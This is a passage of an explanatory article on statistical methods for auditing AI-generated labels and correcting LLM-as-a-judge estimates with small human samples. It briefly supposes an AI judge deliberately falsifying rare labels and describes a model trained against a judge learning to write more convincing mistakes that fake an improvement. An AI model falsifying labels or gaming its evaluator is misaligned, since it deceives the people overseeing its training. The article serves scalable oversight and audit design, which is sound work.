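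Very small probabilities of checking a label also make the estimate unstable. If a label with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked is checked and found wrong, that one error adds 10 points to the estimate. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), sampling in proportion to a language model's stated uncertainty often gave wide intervals for this reason, and moving the probabilities part of the way towards uniform sampling fixed the problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which concentrates human labels on groups of people whose views the AI predicts badly, also mixes in some uniform sampling.

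To decide how much more often to check doubtful labels, the developer can use a rule for estimating an average that Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. The chance of a check should be proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, given everything known before the check. For an error rate of $e$, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is 0.43 for the human labels in the table and 0.25 for the accepted labels. The developer should therefore be about 1.7 times as likely to check a human label, not 20 times. With 1,950 checks, the standard error is 0.78 points under the design in the table and about 0.6 under the best design. A plain random sample, the simplest audit, does nearly as well as the best design here, also with a standard error of about 0.6.

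Adaptive sampling helps more where uncertainty varies more. On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to narrow their interval to 10 points, while the strongest rival method needed 1,100. Their interval also stays valid if the developer monitors it during labeling and stops once it is narrow enough, whereas an ordinary 95% interval would lose its guarantee.

The same weights give unbiased data for refitting the router. The developer multiplies each audited example's training loss by $1/\pi_i$, so the weighted total matches, on average, the loss over the whole dataset. But weighting doesn't add information, and the 950 checks of accepted labels include only about 50 of the missed hard comparisons, with 20 errors among them, which may be too few for a router to learn much from. The developer also needs an ordinary rater's label on each of these examples, because the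 router has to learn whether that rater would have done better.

### How many checks

Suppose a developer checks 149 random labels and finds no errors. If 2% of the labels were wrong, the chance of this would be

$$0.98^{149} \approx 0.049$$

so the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. At 25 checks an hour, this takes six hours, whether the dataset has 100,000 labels or 10 million. For a different limit $\varepsilon$, the number of checks is roughly $3/\varepsilon$. Each error found raises the requirement: a 2% limit takes 236 checks with one error and 313 with two.

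A dataset's error rate must be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If 1% of labels are wrong, an audit of 149 labels finds no errors only 22% of the time. Rare errors are also easy to miss. If an AI judge deliberately falsified one label in 1,000, 149 checks would have a 14% chance of including a falsified label, and raising that chance to 95% would take 2,995 checks.

A developer who wants a separate limit for each topic needs many more checks:

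| What the audit shows if it finds no errors | Checks | Hours at 25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% overall | 149 | 6 |
| Below 2% in each of 20 topics, 95% confidence per topic | 2,980 | 119 |
| Below 2% in all 20 topics at once, 95% confidence | 5,940 | 238 |

The last row needs 297 checks per topic because each of the 20 tests is allowed to fail only 0.25% of the time. The developer also has to sample within topics. A random sample of the whole dataset would need about 14,900 checks to include 149 from a topic that makes up 1% of the data.

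### When the checker is wrong

Suppose the checking human is wrong 15% of the time. Even if every label in the dataset is correct, the checker will dispute about 22 of 149 labels. The chance that the checker disputes none of them is about 3 in 100 billion, so in practice no dataset can pass.

The developer could try to subtract the checker's errors. For a choice between two answers, if the checker's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the disagreement rate $D$ is

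$$D = 0.15 + 0.70\,\varepsilon$$

If the checker is wrong 15% of the time, a dataset with 2% wrong labels gives 16.4% disagreement, compared with 15% for a perfect dataset. The developer then needs about 1,760 checks for even a 50% chance of showing that a perfect dataset has fewer than 2% wrong labels. The estimate of the checker's error rate must also be accurate. If the true rate is 14% and the developer assumes 15%, a dataset with 2% wrong labels appears to have 0.6%.

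Mistakes that the checker shares with the AI judge do more damage to the audit. Suppose the checker still disputes 15% of the correct labels but also disputes only 15% of the wrong ones, because the fluent false answers that fooled the AI judge usually fool the checker too. Then $D$ is 15% whatever the error rate, so the audit gives no information about it. A panel of five such checkers would not be enough either, because even if their mistakes were independent, the majority would dispute 2.7% of the correct labels, which is above the 2% limit. An audit for low error rates needs specialists, careful checking with sources, or questions with known answers.

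### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

An audit can also measure the supervised model, for instance by estimating the share of its answers that are correct. Several estimators combine the AI judge's labels for every answer with a small sample of human labels, which gives a more precise estimate than the human sample alone. These estimators assume that the human labels are correct.

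Suppose the AI judge marks 80% of 100,000 answers as correct, and humans check a random 500:

| | Human marks correct | Human marks incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge marks correct | 355 | 45 |
| AI judge marks incorrect | 15 | 85 |

**Prediction-powered inference**, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, starts with the AI judge's average over all $N$ answers and subtracts its average error on the $n$ answers that humans checked:

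$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the AI judge's verdict and $y$ is the human's. The judge marked 400 of the 500 answers correct and the humans marked 370, so the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%. The humans' average is also 74%, so the gain is in precision. The 95% interval shrinks from ±3.8 points to ±3.0, which is equivalent to having about 830 human labels instead of 500. The method requires no assumptions about the judge's accuracy, but both samples must come from the same distribution.

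A bad judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight $\lambda$ can prevent this, and *PPI++* (2023) chooses the weight automatically. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that with a suitable choice its variance is no higher than with human labels alone. In the example, the best weight is 0.74, which narrows the interval slightly further, to ±2.8.

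*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which is when a developer would most like the savings. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

### Correcting for known error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, use a correction from medical testing. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all answers, the estimate is

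$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 355/370, or 96%, and $q_0$ is 85/130, or 65%. The estimate is again 74%, but the interval is ±4.2 points, wider than with human labels alone. This is common. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% before the method can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited AI labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials.

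The method is useful because it can survive a change in the supervised model. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps using the corrections from the original 500 checks:

| Method | Interval at first | Estimate after true accuracy rises to 90% | Estimate after the judge starts accepting 60% of wrong answers, with true accuracy still 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.0 | 84% | 81% |
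| Sensitivity and specificity | ±4.2 | 90% | 85% |

The second method measures the first change correctly because the judge's error rates stay the same. In the other case, the supervised model has learned to write more convincing mistakes, and the method shows an 11-point improvement that never happened. Reinforcement learning against a judge can cause this change, so a developer needs fresh human checks after each round of training. Fiedler (2026) warns of the same problem in comparisons between models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If two models share one set of corrections, the estimate can favour the worse model with high apparent confidence, as it did in a case study on the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

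**Constrained maximum likelihood** estimates the supervised model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the values that make all the observed labels most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range computed from the human-labelled sample. An earlier version, *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, appeared at ICLR 2026 workshops and relied on known bounds on the judge's performance.

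The restriction keeps a small human sample from producing implausible error rates. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as 10% more human labels would. Fitting separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%. But the restriction can bias the estimate. If a developer fixes the judge's error rates at wrong values, more data won't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues prove this for fixed values, but their theory doesn't cover ranges computed from the same human labels that the estimate uses.

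All of these estimators correct an average but don't change the individual labels. In the example, about 9,000 of the 100,000 answers are wrongly labeled "correct" and 3,000 are wrongly labeled "incorrect". The developer now knows that the judge's labels overstate the share of correct answers by 6 points, but not which 12,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model trained on the dataset would learn from those errors. The developer can still use the estimate to decide whether to reject the dataset, accept fewer AI labels or pay for more human ones.

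### Modelling how people and AI judges differ

Bridge, a statistical model from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, goes a step further and adjusts the probability attached to each rating. It assumes that human ratings depend on a hidden score $Z^h$, and that the AI judge's score is a distorted version of it:

$$Z^{l} = \beta Z^{h} + \gamma^\top X$$

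$X$ lists features of the answers, such as length, and $\gamma$ measures how much more the judge rewards each feature than people do. The developer computes $Z^l$ from the judge's probabilities, then fits the remaining unknowns to human labels.

Suppose the judge gives a short answer A a 60% chance of being better than a longer answer B. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1 had a coefficient of −0.54 for length, so it rewarded length less than people did. If B's advantage in length is one standard deviation above average, $\beta$ is 1 and ties are impossible, the model adds 0.54 to B's log-odds. B then has a 53% chance of being the human choice, so the label changes from A to B.

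With six judges and 20 to 320 human labels, Bridge improved accuracy and calibration over the judges' raw output, and it matched or beat a simple logistic regression. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judge's scores, without any features. Compared with human voters on Chatbot Arena, all six judges undervalued length and creativity and overvalued bold text. The length finding goes against the common worry that AI judges reward long answers too much.

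Bridge can correct only those differences between people and the judge that follow a pattern in the chosen features. It would shift every similar pair in the same direction, including pairs where the judge was already right. If people and the judge both prefer the warm, wrong answer about the Moon, there is no difference to correct. Maia Polo and colleagues caution that missing features or a wrong formula can make the fitted coefficients misleading.

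### When experts can only rule answers out

Some questions are beyond any one person's competence. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate an AI system's accuracy without a full answer key.

Each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different expert's field. The developer picks an expert at random and asks only whether the correct answer lies in that expert's field. If the expert says yes, the developer has an ordinary label, and otherwise one option is ruled out. Because the expert is chosen at random, every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

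Let $A$ be the AI's accuracy and $q$ the share of these questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of $K-1$ wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. Solving for $A$ gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time answers 70% of questions correctly (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

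A "no" carries less information than an ordinary label, so with $K$ options and accuracy $A$, the developer needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ "no" answers to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 4 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with sixteen options and 20% accuracy. Expert mistakes are also amplified, since an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes an error of $K-1$ points in $A$.

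Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks, using the known answers to simulate the experts. Combining ordinary labels with ruled-out options matched the full answer key on MMLU-Pro, at 78.0% accuracy, and beat it on GPQA, a small set of hard science questions, by 65.1% to 59.5%. They also used the ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, which beat manually designed ones on three benchmarks. They reported the better of two versions of the signal. Real experts, who may hesitate or have overlapping fields, have not yet tried the protocol.

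The method doesn't help with ordinary preference labels, because ruling out one of two answers is the same as choosing the other. The developer would have to ask a question with more options, such as which part of a long answer contains the mistake. Yin and colleagues give the example of a software fault that no engineer can locate, although each can say it isn't in their own component. A developer could use such questions to measure an AI judge's competence on a topic that no single rater could check, as long as the correct answer always falls within some expert's field.
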